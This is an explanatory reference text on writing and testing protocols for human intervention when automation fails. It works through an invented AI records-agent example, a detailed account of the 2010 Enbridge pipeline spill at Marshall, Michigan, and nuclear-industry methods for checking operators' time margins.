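# Protocols for human action when automation fails: how to design, write and test them, and why people still act late

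## What a failure-response protocol must settle

A failure-response protocol is a written procedure that sets out, before an automated system fails, when people must intervene, who acts, how, and by when. Operators of pipelines, nuclear plants and airliners have written such procedures for decades, and companies that run driverless cars or AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) now have to write them too. A sound rule does not guarantee prompt action. In 2010, controllers pumped oil into a ruptured pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, although their company's rule gave them ten minutes to explain abnormal signals or shut down. But an organisation still has to write the protocol first, because nobody can follow, practise or test a rule whose main terms are missing.

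Several older kinds of document cover part of what a failure-response protocol must settle. An alarm response explains what one alarm means and what the operator should check or do first. An abnormal procedure is for a disturbance that takes a plant out of normal running but is not yet an emergency. An emergency procedure is for the accident itself and is meant to bring the system to a safe state, in which harm won't grow if people leave the system alone while they work out what happened. A software runbook, or playbook, lists the steps an on-call engineer follows to diagnose and repair a fault in a computer service.

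The divisions between these documents are as much organisational as technical. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, for a British nuclear plant, separates normal, abnormal and emergency operation partly by the staffing and procedures each needs. The basic principles in Google's *Incident Response* mostly concern people: a clear line of command, defined roles, and a habit of declaring incidents early. It is harder to establish how much written instructions help. *The anatomy of a great playbook entry*, a blog post for programmers, quotes Google's engineers as saying that playbooks improved average repair time roughly threefold, but this is a firm's estimate of its own practice.

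### What counts as a failure

*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) notes that, to the people at the controls, any loss of the automation's help and any wrong behaviour is a failure of the automation, whichever part caused it. An engineer may use a narrower definition, under which a controller did not fail if it received false sensor data and followed its program correctly. A protocol needs the wider definition because the person who must use it sees what the system does but often cannot see why.

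Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* summarises Skraaning and Jamieson's position on what counts as an automation failure. They consider it too narrow to count only breakdowns of the automation itself, and too broad to count every human misconception about it. Their paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), sorts failures by mechanism, meaning a characteristic pattern of behaviour in an unfolding event, rather than by root cause. In an elementary failure, the automation loses a function. A systemic failure arises among interdependent parts, for example when a component breaks and the automation carries on regardless. An interaction breakdown lies in the way the design connects people and machine, as with a mode of operation that the crew cannot see.

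Those categories are for researchers who want to use realistic failures in experiments. In a reply to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson stress that they did not group mechanisms by their effect on the operator. A protocol writer has to start from that effect, and for the operator, failures take four forms.

The system may stop entirely, or stop supplying something. Ice on the instruments of Midwest Express Flight 490 left the crew without reliable airspeed readings. This kind of loss is usually easy to spot, and the hard part is managing without the missing function.

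Automation may visibly do the wrong thing. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time, and kept doing so while a false sensor reading persisted. Boeing's designers expected pilots to recognise this as runaway trim, a known fault, and use its checklist. But according to van Paassen and colleagues, the failed sensor also set off many other alarms, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the nose-down commands began.

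Automation may act wrongly without an alarm. *Human Factors in Automation Design*, by Lee and Seppelt, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal and its electronic chart went on plotting a position estimated from speed and heading. The chart did not show how poor its data had become, and the crew followed it for more than 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Automatic control can even hide a fault by cancelling out the early drift, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called this camouflage and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead.

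Automation may also work as designed in a situation that its designers did not foresee. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, the automatic throttle cut engine power as it would in the last moments of a landing, while the aircraft was still on its approach. Cases like this led Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), to argue that specialists should concentrate on how the display conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or "performs as designed". Skraaning and Jamieson reply that specialists must understand the recurring mechanisms before choosing a remedy. For protocol writers, Mumaw's point means that wording cannot compensate if no display shows the condition that should start an intervention.

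The four forms overlap (MCAS, too, followed its program), and experiments cover them unevenly. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving-automation research by Kanaan and Donmez, in which 82 studies used unexpected or hidden modes and only two used a systemic failure. Much of what is known about how people respond to systemic failures therefore comes from accidents, where the response was late or wrong. Accident reports are good evidence of how an intervention can go wrong, but poor evidence of how often it does.

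### Five steps from signal to result

Whatever form the failure takes, people have to notice that something is off, interpret it, decide whether to intervene, act, and confirm that the action worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight of AI systems as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Within monitoring, it separates detecting a cue from interpreting it. This distinction is useful because each step can fail while the others go well.

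The crew of the Royal Majesty never noticed the failure, while the pilots of the 737 MAX saw many signs of trouble but could not make sense of them in time. Failures may be even harder to interpret when the machine seems intelligent. Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams flew a simulated drone with a teammate who posed as an AI and made scripted mistakes. When a display failed, the other members passed each other the missing information and carried on. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they badgered it or gave up on the target, and some concluded that they must be at fault because the AI ought to know the task better than newcomers did.

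A decision can stall when two people share the duty to make it. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in a hiring case with two official overseers. Action can fail because the person lacks a suitable control. For example, a driver whose car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may understand the error at once but have no quick way to override it. Confirmation is difficult for anyone out of practice. Bainbridge observed that such a person may be unable to tell whether an odd reading means that the system is faulty or that the last correction was clumsy.

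### What automation leaves to people

That last difficulty is part of a larger argument that Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made mainly about industrial process plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, including the abnormal cases, which are rare and hard. The operator's skill fades, because manual control and knowledge of the process both depend on regular use. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly starts with very little knowledge of the plant's current state. A takeover also demands more skill than ordinary running, because something is usually already wrong.

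Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where almost nothing happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

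Her short paper relies on reasoning and presents no new measurements, but later evidence and experience have mostly supported it. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, judged the problems still unresolved in his 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*. He also cites an older experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automatic one. Training can also lag behind changes in the job. Lee and Seppelt report that 75% of the items on a US Coast Guard examination for radar operators tested skills that the new equipment had taken over.

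In a human factors report on Flight 1951 for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) objected to the manufacturer's advice, which in effect told crews to distrust the machine, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. The captain was an instructor with close to 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, and Dekker doubted that other airlines could count on their own training and procedures to protect crews from a similar surprise. The advice also did not change a design in which a single fault could lead to disaster.

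Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her criticism to training and procedures in general, which they argue can worsen the problems they are meant to solve. If they are right, a protocol should not try to script everything. It can settle the decisions that people can make calmly in advance and leave the operator's attention free for the rest. Bainbridge recommended shutting the system down automatically, without involving the operator, where the condition and the remedy are both exact and stopping is simple and cheap.

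### Seven items to fix in advance

What people can settle at a desk comes to seven items:

1. The trigger: the observable condition that puts the protocol into force.
2. The decision owner: the one named person or role that must decide whether to intervene.
3. The action: what people do to the system, in enough detail for a qualified person to do it unsupervised.
4. The deadline: the latest moment for the action, counted from a point that everyone can identify.
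5. The default action: what people must do if the situation is still unexplained when the allowed time runs out.
6. Confirmation: the reading or check that shows whether the action worked.
7. Conditions for restart: what must be true, and who must agree, before the system runs again.

Nuclear plants have long had counterparts to most of these. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, recommends that emergency procedures contain decision points with criteria for each action, and that plants make clear who is responsible for carrying them out. Procedures written for a particular accident should list the symptoms that identify it, the operator's immediate actions, any checks that automatic actions have taken place, and the later steps to normal conditions or a stable shutdown. The agency also calls for entry and exit conditions for every procedure, and for analysis of when operators must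 act. For AI systems, Gaube and colleagues propose a template that includes decision thresholds, escalation procedures and the authority to halt the system. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it clarified responsibilities. Those trials did not address whether it would make anyone intervene sooner.

The default action is the item managers are most likely to resist, because it commits them to a stop that may prove unnecessary. But if the protocol omits it and time runs out while people are still discussing what the signals mean, the system keeps running without anyone having decided that it should.

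### An invented example: the records agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. This records agent corrects addresses, merges duplicate entries and puts dates into a standard format. It edits 40 records a minute. Staff can restore up to 2,000 wrong edits from a backup. Beyond that, they must rebuild records by hand.

The agent could fail in any of the four ways. It may stop, which leaves a backlog but does little other harm. It may put text into telephone fields, in which case the database rejects the entries and error messages pile up. It may merge different customers who share a name, and no error appears because each merged record looks valid. Or the company may buy a competitor whose files put the day before the month, and the agent, following its instructions exactly, swaps the two in a few thousand dates, so that 4 March becomes 3 April.

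The company's written rule is "monitor the agent and intervene if necessary". Such rules are common. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube and colleagues write that what this oversight should involve is "typically unspecified". The first half of the company's rule is nearly impossible to follow, because the agent makes an edit every second and a half and nobody can read at that pace for a whole shift. The second half is a discretion clause, an instruction that leaves the choice to the operator.

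Suppose the agent begins merging the wrong customer records at 10:00, and at 10:10 an analyst notices three merged records that look odd. By then the agent has made 400 edits. The rule contains no trigger, so she has to decide for herself whether three odd records make it "necessary" to intervene, or whether it would take thirty, or a customer's complaint. The rule also doesn't name a decision owner. She could stop the agent herself, ask her manager, or write to the team that built it, and she, her manager and the team could each reasonably assume that the decision belonged to someone else.

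If she decides to intervene, the rule doesn't say how. She might pause the agent, withdraw its permission to write to the database, or start reversing its latest edits, and a pause might still let through the edits already in the queue. The rule also gives her no deadline, although the backup imposes one. If every edit is wrong, the agent passes the limit soon after 10:50. The rule sets no default action if nobody can explain the merges by then, so the agent keeps editing while her colleagues investigate. It doesn't say how to confirm that the agent has stopped, so she may take the word "paused" on a screen as proof, when it would be better to check whether the count of edited records has stopped rising. It also sets no conditions for restarting the agent, so a colleague on the afternoon shift who sees a growing backlog and an idle agent can switch it back on.

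## A ten-minute rule that did not stop the pumps: Marshall, Michigan, 2010

The company in the invented example had almost nothing in writing, but Enbridge, the Canadian firm whose pipeline burst at Marshall, had most of the seven items: observable triggers, a ten-minute deadline, shutdown as the default action, an operator with authority to order it, and conditions for restart. Even so, more than 17 hours passed before its staff learned from an outsider that the pipe had broken. The fullest account is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

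Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario, and Enbridge ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. On Sunday, 25 July 2010, a corroded section cracked open 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pumping station. About 843,000 gallons escaped into wetlands, a creek and the Kalamazoo River. Staff pumped 81 percent of that into the broken line during two attempts to restart it. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By October 2011, Enbridge put the cost of the response at about $767 million.

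### The rules in force

The company adopted the ten-minute rule after a very similar mistake. In March 1991 another of its pipelines ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and released 1.7 million gallons. Controllers in Edmonton blamed the odd readings on vapour in the line and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Afterwards the company told its regulator that an operator who could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes would have to shut the line down and isolate it until someone had verified or corrected the situation.

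The NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Group Chairman Factual Report* (2012), completed three months before the final report, notes that under the 1991 text, operators were also not to change the pumps or the flow rate until they were reasonably certain of a leak or the ten minutes were up, whichever came first. The rule therefore did not allow them to use that time to pump harder and see what happened.

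By 2010 the limit appeared in several of the control centre's procedures, alongside some stricter rules:

| Situation | What staff had to do |
|---|---|
| One or two leak triggers | Rule out a leak within ten minutes or shut down |
| Three or more leak triggers | Shut down at once and make emergency notifications to field staff |
| Alarm from the leak-detection software | Finish analysing it within ten minutes or shut down |
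| Suspected vapour gap in the line | Close the gap within ten minutes, or shut down, isolate the line and have field staff look for a leak |
| More than 10 percent of the pumped oil missing at the terminals | Treat it as a confirmed leak |

The leak triggers included a sudden drop in pressure, a sudden change in flow, an active leak alarm, and a pumping station that shut itself down while pressure fell. The more of them an operator saw, the less time he had to look for a cause other than a leak. He could also stop a line whenever he thought that would be safer.

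Two shift leads supervised the control room, an analyst on each shift interpreted the leak-detection software, and a more senior supervisor was on call. Each operator ran at least two pipelines from one console, and the one responsible for Line 6B ran four.

### Two conditions that look alike

The vapour gap, which pipeline staff call column separation, forms when pressure in the pipe falls low enough for the oil to start vaporising. This usually happens on high ground, or after oil has drained to lower parts of an idle line. The gap restricts the flow, so little of the oil pumped in comes out at the other end. Operators close the gap by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil.

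A rupture also lowers the pressure and leaves a void in the line, so on the instruments it looks much like column separation. But the remedy for column separation is to pump in more oil, which makes the spill worse if the pipe has ruptured.

Enbridge's leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, could not settle whether the pipe was leaking. It calculated how much oil should be flowing between two points and raised an alarm when the meter readings did not match. According to the NTSB's factual report, the threshold was a discrepancy of roughly 50 cubic metres over five minutes, 100 over twenty minutes or 300 over two hours. The calculation assumed a pipe full of liquid, and analysts knew that vapour made it unreliable. But a large leak could itself produce vapour, giving analysts a reason to disbelieve a genuine alarm.

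Other evidence pointed away from column separation. The ground around Marshall is nearly flat, with a net rise of about 30 feet to the next pumping station. In the year before the accident, staff had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. But one analyst told investigators that column separation accounted for three of the five calls he took in a typical shift, and few of the operators and shift leads had experienced a rupture. The NTSB considered it natural for them to assume the familiar cause. It was a reasonable first guess, but they held on to it through the night, even though a missed rupture would send oil into a river and a needless shutdown would only delay some deliveries.

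### Sunday evening: the alarms clear

The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., near the end of a planned shutdown. Stopping the line took only a few minutes, and it was then to stay idle for ten hours. The operator had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months' leave, and his mentor, beside him, was working on something else. Three alarms appeared almost together: an invalid pressure reading, low pressure on the intake side of the Marshall station, and the station's own automatic shutdown. The operator was stopping that station just then, so the alarms looked like effects of his own actions.

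At 6:03 the software raised its five-minute alarm, which indicates the largest leaks. Two minutes later the analyst told the operator that column separation near Marshall had caused it. The alarm soon cleared, as leak alarms do once a line stops and there is no flow left to compare. The analysts' supervisor later called this common knowledge, but it wasn't in the procedures. The operator and his mentor stopped worrying, although pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

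According to the NTSB, the operator had seen three leak triggers: the pressure drop, the station's shutdown and the leak alarm. The procedure then required an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications to the field. The line was already stopping for other reasons, so staff had carried out the shutdown without noticing that the procedure applied. They did not make the notifications, which might have led someone to check the line.

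A new shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge required outgoing staff to pass on certain information but did not require a written record. The incoming operator told investigators he had heard nothing about the alarms. According to the NTSB's factual report, the outgoing operator said he had mentioned them.

At 9:25 p.m. a resident called 911 about a very strong smell of "either natural gas or maybe crude oil". Firefighters searched with a gas detector, found nothing and returned to their station. More calls followed overnight, but nobody passed them on to Enbridge.

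### Monday, before dawn: two restarts

The night operator started Line 6B at 4:04 a.m. He expected trouble because the Niles station, upstream of Marshall, was out of use while an inspection tool passed through the line. The outage gave everyone a ready explanation for low pressure. The first leak alarm came at 4:12, and the night analyst blamed column separation.

By 4:24 the operator had reported to a shift lead that the line had been running for ten minutes with almost no pressure beyond Marshall. Under the approved procedure he should have shut it down. The shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping, and he started a larger pump.

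Meanwhile a colleague pointed the other shift lead to a draft procedure that Enbridge had sent round for comment in May. Under the draft, staff starting a line with a *known* column separation would first calculate how long the line should take to fill, and the ten minutes would begin only after that time had passed. The shift lead estimated that filling would take 20 minutes. More alarms came in, and the operator told the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two."

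By 5:00 he had overrun even the estimate. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. He shut the line down at 5:03, after 59 minutes.

At about 6:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and brought the analyst into the call. The supervisor thought they could either treat the problem as a leak or try again. According to the NTSB's factual report, the shift lead then suggested consulting regional management, and the supervisor asked what the procedures required. The next step depended on how they classified the alarm, so the supervisor asked the analyst, who replied, "Just call it a false alarm." The shift lead turned to the page for false alarms, which allowed staff to resume normal operation, and the supervisor approved another start.

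The terminal operator at Sarnia, who could follow the line on his own screen, could hardly believe it. He told investigators that he had already suggested there might be a leak, but the analyst had dismissed the idea and he had let it drop because he was busy. The second start came at about 7:20, and the alarms returned by 7:36. Pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, and the operator stopped the line at 7:52.

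Shortly afterwards, one of the two men said that it looked like a leak and that "something about this feels wrong". The NTSB's final report attributes the remark to the pipeline operator, while its factual report attributes the suspicion to the man at the terminal. In either case, the man who correctly suspected a leak went home at the end of his shift without acting on it.

### Monday morning: silence as evidence

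The day operator looked at the previous evening's data, which nobody on the night shift had done. He or she found the pressure collapse at Marshall and told a shift lead. According to the NTSB's factual report, a night shift lead had missed the collapse because he reviewed the pressure records only as far back as the 4:00 a.m. start, ten hours after it happened.

At 10:16 a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager was "not convinced". He reasoned that nobody had phoned, the weather was perfect, and someone would have noticed the smell if the pipe had ruptured. He was content to let them start the line a third time. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called to report oil in the creek, and within minutes Enbridge's staff were closing valves on both sides of the break.

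The NTSB concluded that staff had misread the lack of outside reports as evidence that the pipe was intact. People in Marshall had been reporting the smell since the previous evening, but to a dispatcher who did not know what it meant. The NTSB also wrote that it had no evidence of anyone in the control centre seeking information from the Marshall area. But its own factual report records that at 9:49 a shift lead phoned an electrician who had walked round the Marshall station looking for oil, to ask what he had seen. The electrician had found nothing, because the break was more than half a mile away. His answer may well have made column separation seem more likely to the staff.

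### What the text got wrong

Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, compared Enbridge's employees to the Keystone Kops. She said that through three shifts they "failed to follow their own shutdown procedures" (*NTSB*, a trade-press article from ISHN). The employees did fail to follow them, but some of those procedures also led them towards a restart.

The most serious defect was that the procedures did not require staff to rule out a leak before accepting another explanation. For instance, if pressure changes did not travel along the line as expected during a startup, and the line had not held enough pressure while idle, the operator had to follow the procedure for column separation. The list of leak triggers also left out two of the plainest signs that night: the failure to build pressure beyond the last working station and the huge shortfall at the terminal. A separate procedure covered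 the shortfall (see the last row of the table), but staff had to think to open it.

Different groups had written the control centre's procedures and the analysts' flowchart, and the two did not match. Control-room staff expected the analyst to call an alarm "valid" or "false", but the flowchart used neither word. When the software showed vapour in the line, the flowchart required the analyst to report column separation, warn that the software was unreliable, and let the operator decide whether to start the line. An honest report would have been that the software could not show whether the alarm was valid. Control-room staff instead treated the alarm as "false" and took that as permission to carry on.

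That label also changed the conditions for restart. Under the column separation procedure, the on-call supervisor could allow the line to run only after field staff had searched for a leak. After a false alarm, staff could restart it without a search or approval. Both procedures arguably applied at 6:35 a.m., and the people on the phone followed the more permissive one.

The operator had final authority on paper to stop the line, but in practice everyone could hold someone else responsible. The analyst told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job. The operator, busy with three other pipelines, expected the shift leads and the analyst to have checked them. Enbridge had chosen shift leads more for their leadership than their technical skill, and one described himself as "first and foremost" a leader of people. The supervisor accepted the analyst's explanation,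 so the analyst ended up leading a team over which he had no formal authority.

### What staff did despite the text

None of this excuses the decision at 4:24. The approved procedure was clear, the ten minutes had passed, and the shift lead who turned to the draft knew that it was a draft. The draft also did not fit the case, because on 26 July staff did not know why the pressure was low. They had used it once before, to start a line that they had deliberately drained into storage tanks, so they knew then where the missing oil was. The draft called for the calculation before the pumps were started, but the shift lead worked out his estimate while they were running.

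The NTSB also faulted operators on both the Sunday and night shifts for accepting column separation without first checking the elevation profile, the pressure history or the alarm log, all of which were available to them.

By a rough estimate, following the written rule would have prevented most of the spill, despite the rule's faults. The two starts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the line in about 91 minutes. At that average rate, a single start that ended after ten minutes would have pumped in about 75,000 gallons, and probably less, because the operator added pumps as he went.

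### Training and tolerated departures

The NTSB found that Enbridge trained its operators thoroughly but individually. Instructors played the other roles in simulator exercises, and operators, shift leads, analysts and supervisors never practised together. Federal rules did not require them to. The simulators did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms, so operators learned to recognise a leak from pressure changes alone. Operators had to requalify every three years. Shift leads, analysts and supervisors all influenced the decision to restart, but they did not have to show that their technical knowledge was current.

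The NTSB compared the supervisor's deference to similar behavior in two earlier accidents. In Detroit in 1990, an airline captain who had just returned from a long absence let his first officer navigate on the ground in poor visibility, and they taxied onto an active runway. In Alaska in 2007, a ship's officer on his first watch left the steering to an experienced but unlicensed helmsman, who ran onto rocks. The cases closely resemble each other, but the experiments on deference covered in a later section are better evidence than a handful of accidents.

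Investigators also found what this reference calls procedural drift, in which people gradually come to accept breaking a written rule because earlier breaches did no visible harm. One operator told them that staff had got used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. Pumping longer often did close a vapour gap, so each overrun seemed to confirm that overruns were safe. The NTSB drew a parallel with the Challenger space shuttle, where an early decision to fly despite unmet requirements made later breaches easier to accept. Its evidence for Enbridge is more limited, consisting mainly of that operator's statement and what staff did that night. It shows that staff tolerated overruns, but not how often they happened.

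Managers were confident that the rule would limit the consequences of any leak because operators would stop the pumps within ten minutes. When the company estimated its worst-case spill, it assumed that recognising a problem and closing the valves would take eight minutes. Managers had reason to doubt this, because the NTSB had found in a 2005 study that controllers were slow to recognise the leak in ten of the 13 hazardous-liquid pipeline accidents it examined.

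### What Enbridge and the regulators changed

Enbridge reaffirmed the ten-minute rule and prohibited operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It added technical specialists to the control room, introduced procedures for documenting shift handovers, and gave on-call managers set questions to ask. Operators now did two emergency simulations a year instead of one. Analysts now had to tell the control room whether an alarm was valid, and nothing more. This stopped them from proposing causes and remedies, but it kept the choice between "valid" and "invalid" that had caused trouble, with no obvious way to report that the software's result was inconclusive.

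In July 2012, the US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), alleged 24 violations, 11 of them for not following established procedures, and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. In Canada, the National Energy Board examined the NTSB's findings and then issued *Order SO-E101-003-2013* (2013), which dealt with the Edmonton control room.

A broader federal rule took another nine years. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) sets out the final rule and the reasons for it. One was a gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, in September 2010, after which the operator took 95 minutes to isolate the break. In 2020 PHMSA had proposed to define a rupture mainly by numbers: an unplanned change in flow, or loss of pressure, of at least 10 percent within 15 minutes. In comments published by GPA Midstream (2020), pipeline associations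 asked to set the criteria in their own written procedures instead.

The final rule introduced the term "notification of potential rupture" for signs of a possible large release that an operator observes or hears about from others. According to slides on the rule published by the National Academies, operators must have written procedures for confirming whether such signs amount to a rupture. Operators that install shut-off valves under the rule must also close them "as soon as practicable but within 30 minutes of rupture identification", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations. The section was still in force when the site last checked for updates in February 2026.

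PHMSA cites Enbridge's slow response as a reason for the rule, but the 30-minute deadline for closing valves starts only when the operator identifies the rupture. At Marshall, Enbridge identified it from the phone call at 11:17 a.m., and staff were closing valves a minute later. Enbridge could therefore have met the deadline despite misreading its instruments for 17 hours. Any protection against another accident like Marshall has to come from the procedures for confirming a potential rupture, which each company writes for itself.

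## Checking that a person has time to act

Enbridge assumed in its spill estimates that eight minutes would be enough to recognise a rupture and close the valves. Anyone who writes a deadline into a protocol makes an assumption of the same kind, and can check it in advance with a subtraction. Time available runs from the start of a failure to the last moment at which action still prevents the harm. Time required is how long people need to notice, interpret, decide, act and confirm. The difference is the time margin:

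time margin = time available − time required

If the protocol takes longer than the time available, nobody can complete it in time, however well trained. If the time available exceeds the time needed, but by less than the likely error in the two estimates, people will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. In either case, the first response has to be automatic, and people take over once the system is in a safe state.

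### Estimating the time available

The time available depends mainly on the system, so engineers estimate it by modelling the failure and working backwards from the harm. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, describe the steps for a nuclear plant. The designer finds the moment by which a safety function must be complete and subtracts the time the equipment needs to complete it, which gives the latest moment for switching the equipment on. The designer then subtracts the delay between the start of the event and the first alarm to get the time the operator has to act.

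This report measures time available from the failure, so time required includes the delay before the alarm. Measuring both from the alarm gives the same margin. But if one team estimates how the plant behaves and another estimates how the operators behave, each may leave the delay for the other to count, and the margin will then look larger than it is.

The result also depends on how fast the engineers assume things will go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows two approaches in its 2007 guidance on fires at nuclear plants. An analyst can assume the worst, for instance that a fire destroys everything in a room at once while the detectors are slow to respond. Or the analyst can model a realistic fire and allow for differences in air flow, detector sensitivity and where the fire starts. The pessimistic approach is simpler, but an analyst who uses it may conclude that people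 have too little time when they would have enough.

### Estimating the time required

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists task analysis, simulation and observation as ways to work out how long people need to act. Task analysis means breaking the job into steps and estimating how long each takes. The NRC's list for a fire includes several steps that are easy to forget when planning at a desk: finding the right procedure, collecting tools and protective equipment, walking to the place, waiting for a colleague to finish an earlier step, and reporting back. ONR also wants time allowed at the start for people to finish what they were doing and make sense of the alarms.

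The NRC also expects a crew to demonstrate the action. The action is feasible if the crew completes it within the time available. It is reliable only if other crews could also complete it in a real fire, where they might face many delays that a demonstration leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff valve wheel, smoke, fire hoses across the floor, or having to reach someone on the far side of the plant. While drafting a rule that it later abandoned, the NRC explored how much extra time would cover such delays, and the results suggested allowing twice the demonstrated time. The NRC does not require that factor, but it is a useful first test.

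Doubling may still be too little. Krois and Haas of Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared response times in training simulators with plant records of real events. Experienced operators of boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator. People who come for simulator training expect an emergency, so they are probably quicker to spot one. Krois and Haas called the comparison only suggestive. Staff had often rounded times in the plant logs to the nearest minute or written them down afterwards, and less experienced operators of pressurised-water reactors showed no such advantage in the simulator.

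### The records agent's fifty minutes

The invented records agent makes 40 edits a minute and the backup covers 2,000, so on the pessimistic assumption that every edit is wrong, staff have 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 minutes to act. If only one edit in ten were wrong, they would have more than eight hours, but they would probably also take longer to notice.

Suppose the company now runs an automatic check every ten minutes, which looks at recent merges and pages the analyst on call if they seem wrong. At worst, the failure begins just after a check, and ten minutes pass before anyone can know about it. The company estimates the other steps by day and by night, with and without a rule that a manager must approve the stop:

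| Step (minutes) | Day, with approval | Day, no approval | Night, with approval | Night, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Notice the page | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Interpret the merges | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Get the manager's approval | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cut the agent's access and confirm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Time required** | 45 | 35 | 60 | 50 |
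| **Time margin** | 5 | 15 | −10 | 0 |

During the day, staff can stop the agent with five minutes to spare. Removing the approval step increases that margin to 15 minutes and needs no new equipment, but the company must then decide whether it trusts an analyst to make the decision. At night, the stop comes ten minutes late if approval is required, and the agent makes 400 edits too many. Without approval, the stop comes exactly at the limit, so even a short delay, such as a forgotten password, would make it late.

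Even the 15-minute margin is less comfortable than it looks, because the estimate for interpreting the merges is only a typical value. Krois and Haas found that operators' response times fitted a log-normal distribution, in which slow responses spread out much further than fast ones. If half the analysts needed no more than 15 minutes to interpret the merges and one in six needed more than 25, then on a log-normal curve one in twenty would need more than about 36 minutes. That would bring the daytime total without approval to about 56 minutes, which is past the limit.

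The NRC suggests several remedies for a plant that fails this comparison. Staff can speed up the task, for example by sharing it among more people or storing equipment where they will use it. They can replace a pessimistic estimate of the time available with a realistic one, if they can defend it. Otherwise they must replace the manual action with other protection, such as automatic fire suppression.

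The company can also increase the time available, because it controls how fast the harm grows. Doubling the 35 minutes, as in the NRC's exercise, gives 70 minutes. Slowing the agent from 40 edits a minute to 28 would raise the time available to 71 minutes.

At night, when the check finds suspicious merges, the software needs to withdraw the agent's permission to edit automatically, before it pages the analyst. At worst, about 400 wrong edits get through, and the analyst can investigate without a deadline. This works only if the check recognises a bad merge. As a cruder safeguard, the company could make the agent pause after every 2,000 edits until a person has reviewed a sample. The agent would then be idle for most of the night unless somebody got up to review the edits, but that delay may be acceptable for a job like tidying addresses.

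### The thirty-minute rule

Nuclear regulators presume that people should not have to act early in a fault. Under the ONR's November 2024 guide, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, then cope without human help for about 30 minutes. The guide cites two international texts that use the same figure. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, wants plants to justify any action that operators must take in less than 30 minutes, and to support it with clear procedures and regular simulator practice. The IAEA gives 30 minutes as an example minimum for actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

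If the control room sends someone out into the plant, the analysis should allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add the time for communication, travel and the work itself. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no 60-minute rule for these actions.

ONR acknowledges that the figure is a design principle and does not come from measurements of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a sudden event, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. The NRC made a similar assumption in a 1982 cost estimate, described in its *Item B-17*. Its staff assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. They warned that the uncertainties in their analysis were very large.

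In ONR's scheme, the 30 minutes are a minimum. The plant's owner may not count on any action sooner, even if analysis shows that a crew would be ready to act after 20 minutes, and must use 40 minutes if the crew would need 40. The crew must then finish while the equipment can still bring the plant to a safe state. ONR also recommends testing whether a small, foreseeable delay would turn success into failure, as it would for the records agent at night.

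Operators may still act during the 30 minutes. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal that started it persists.

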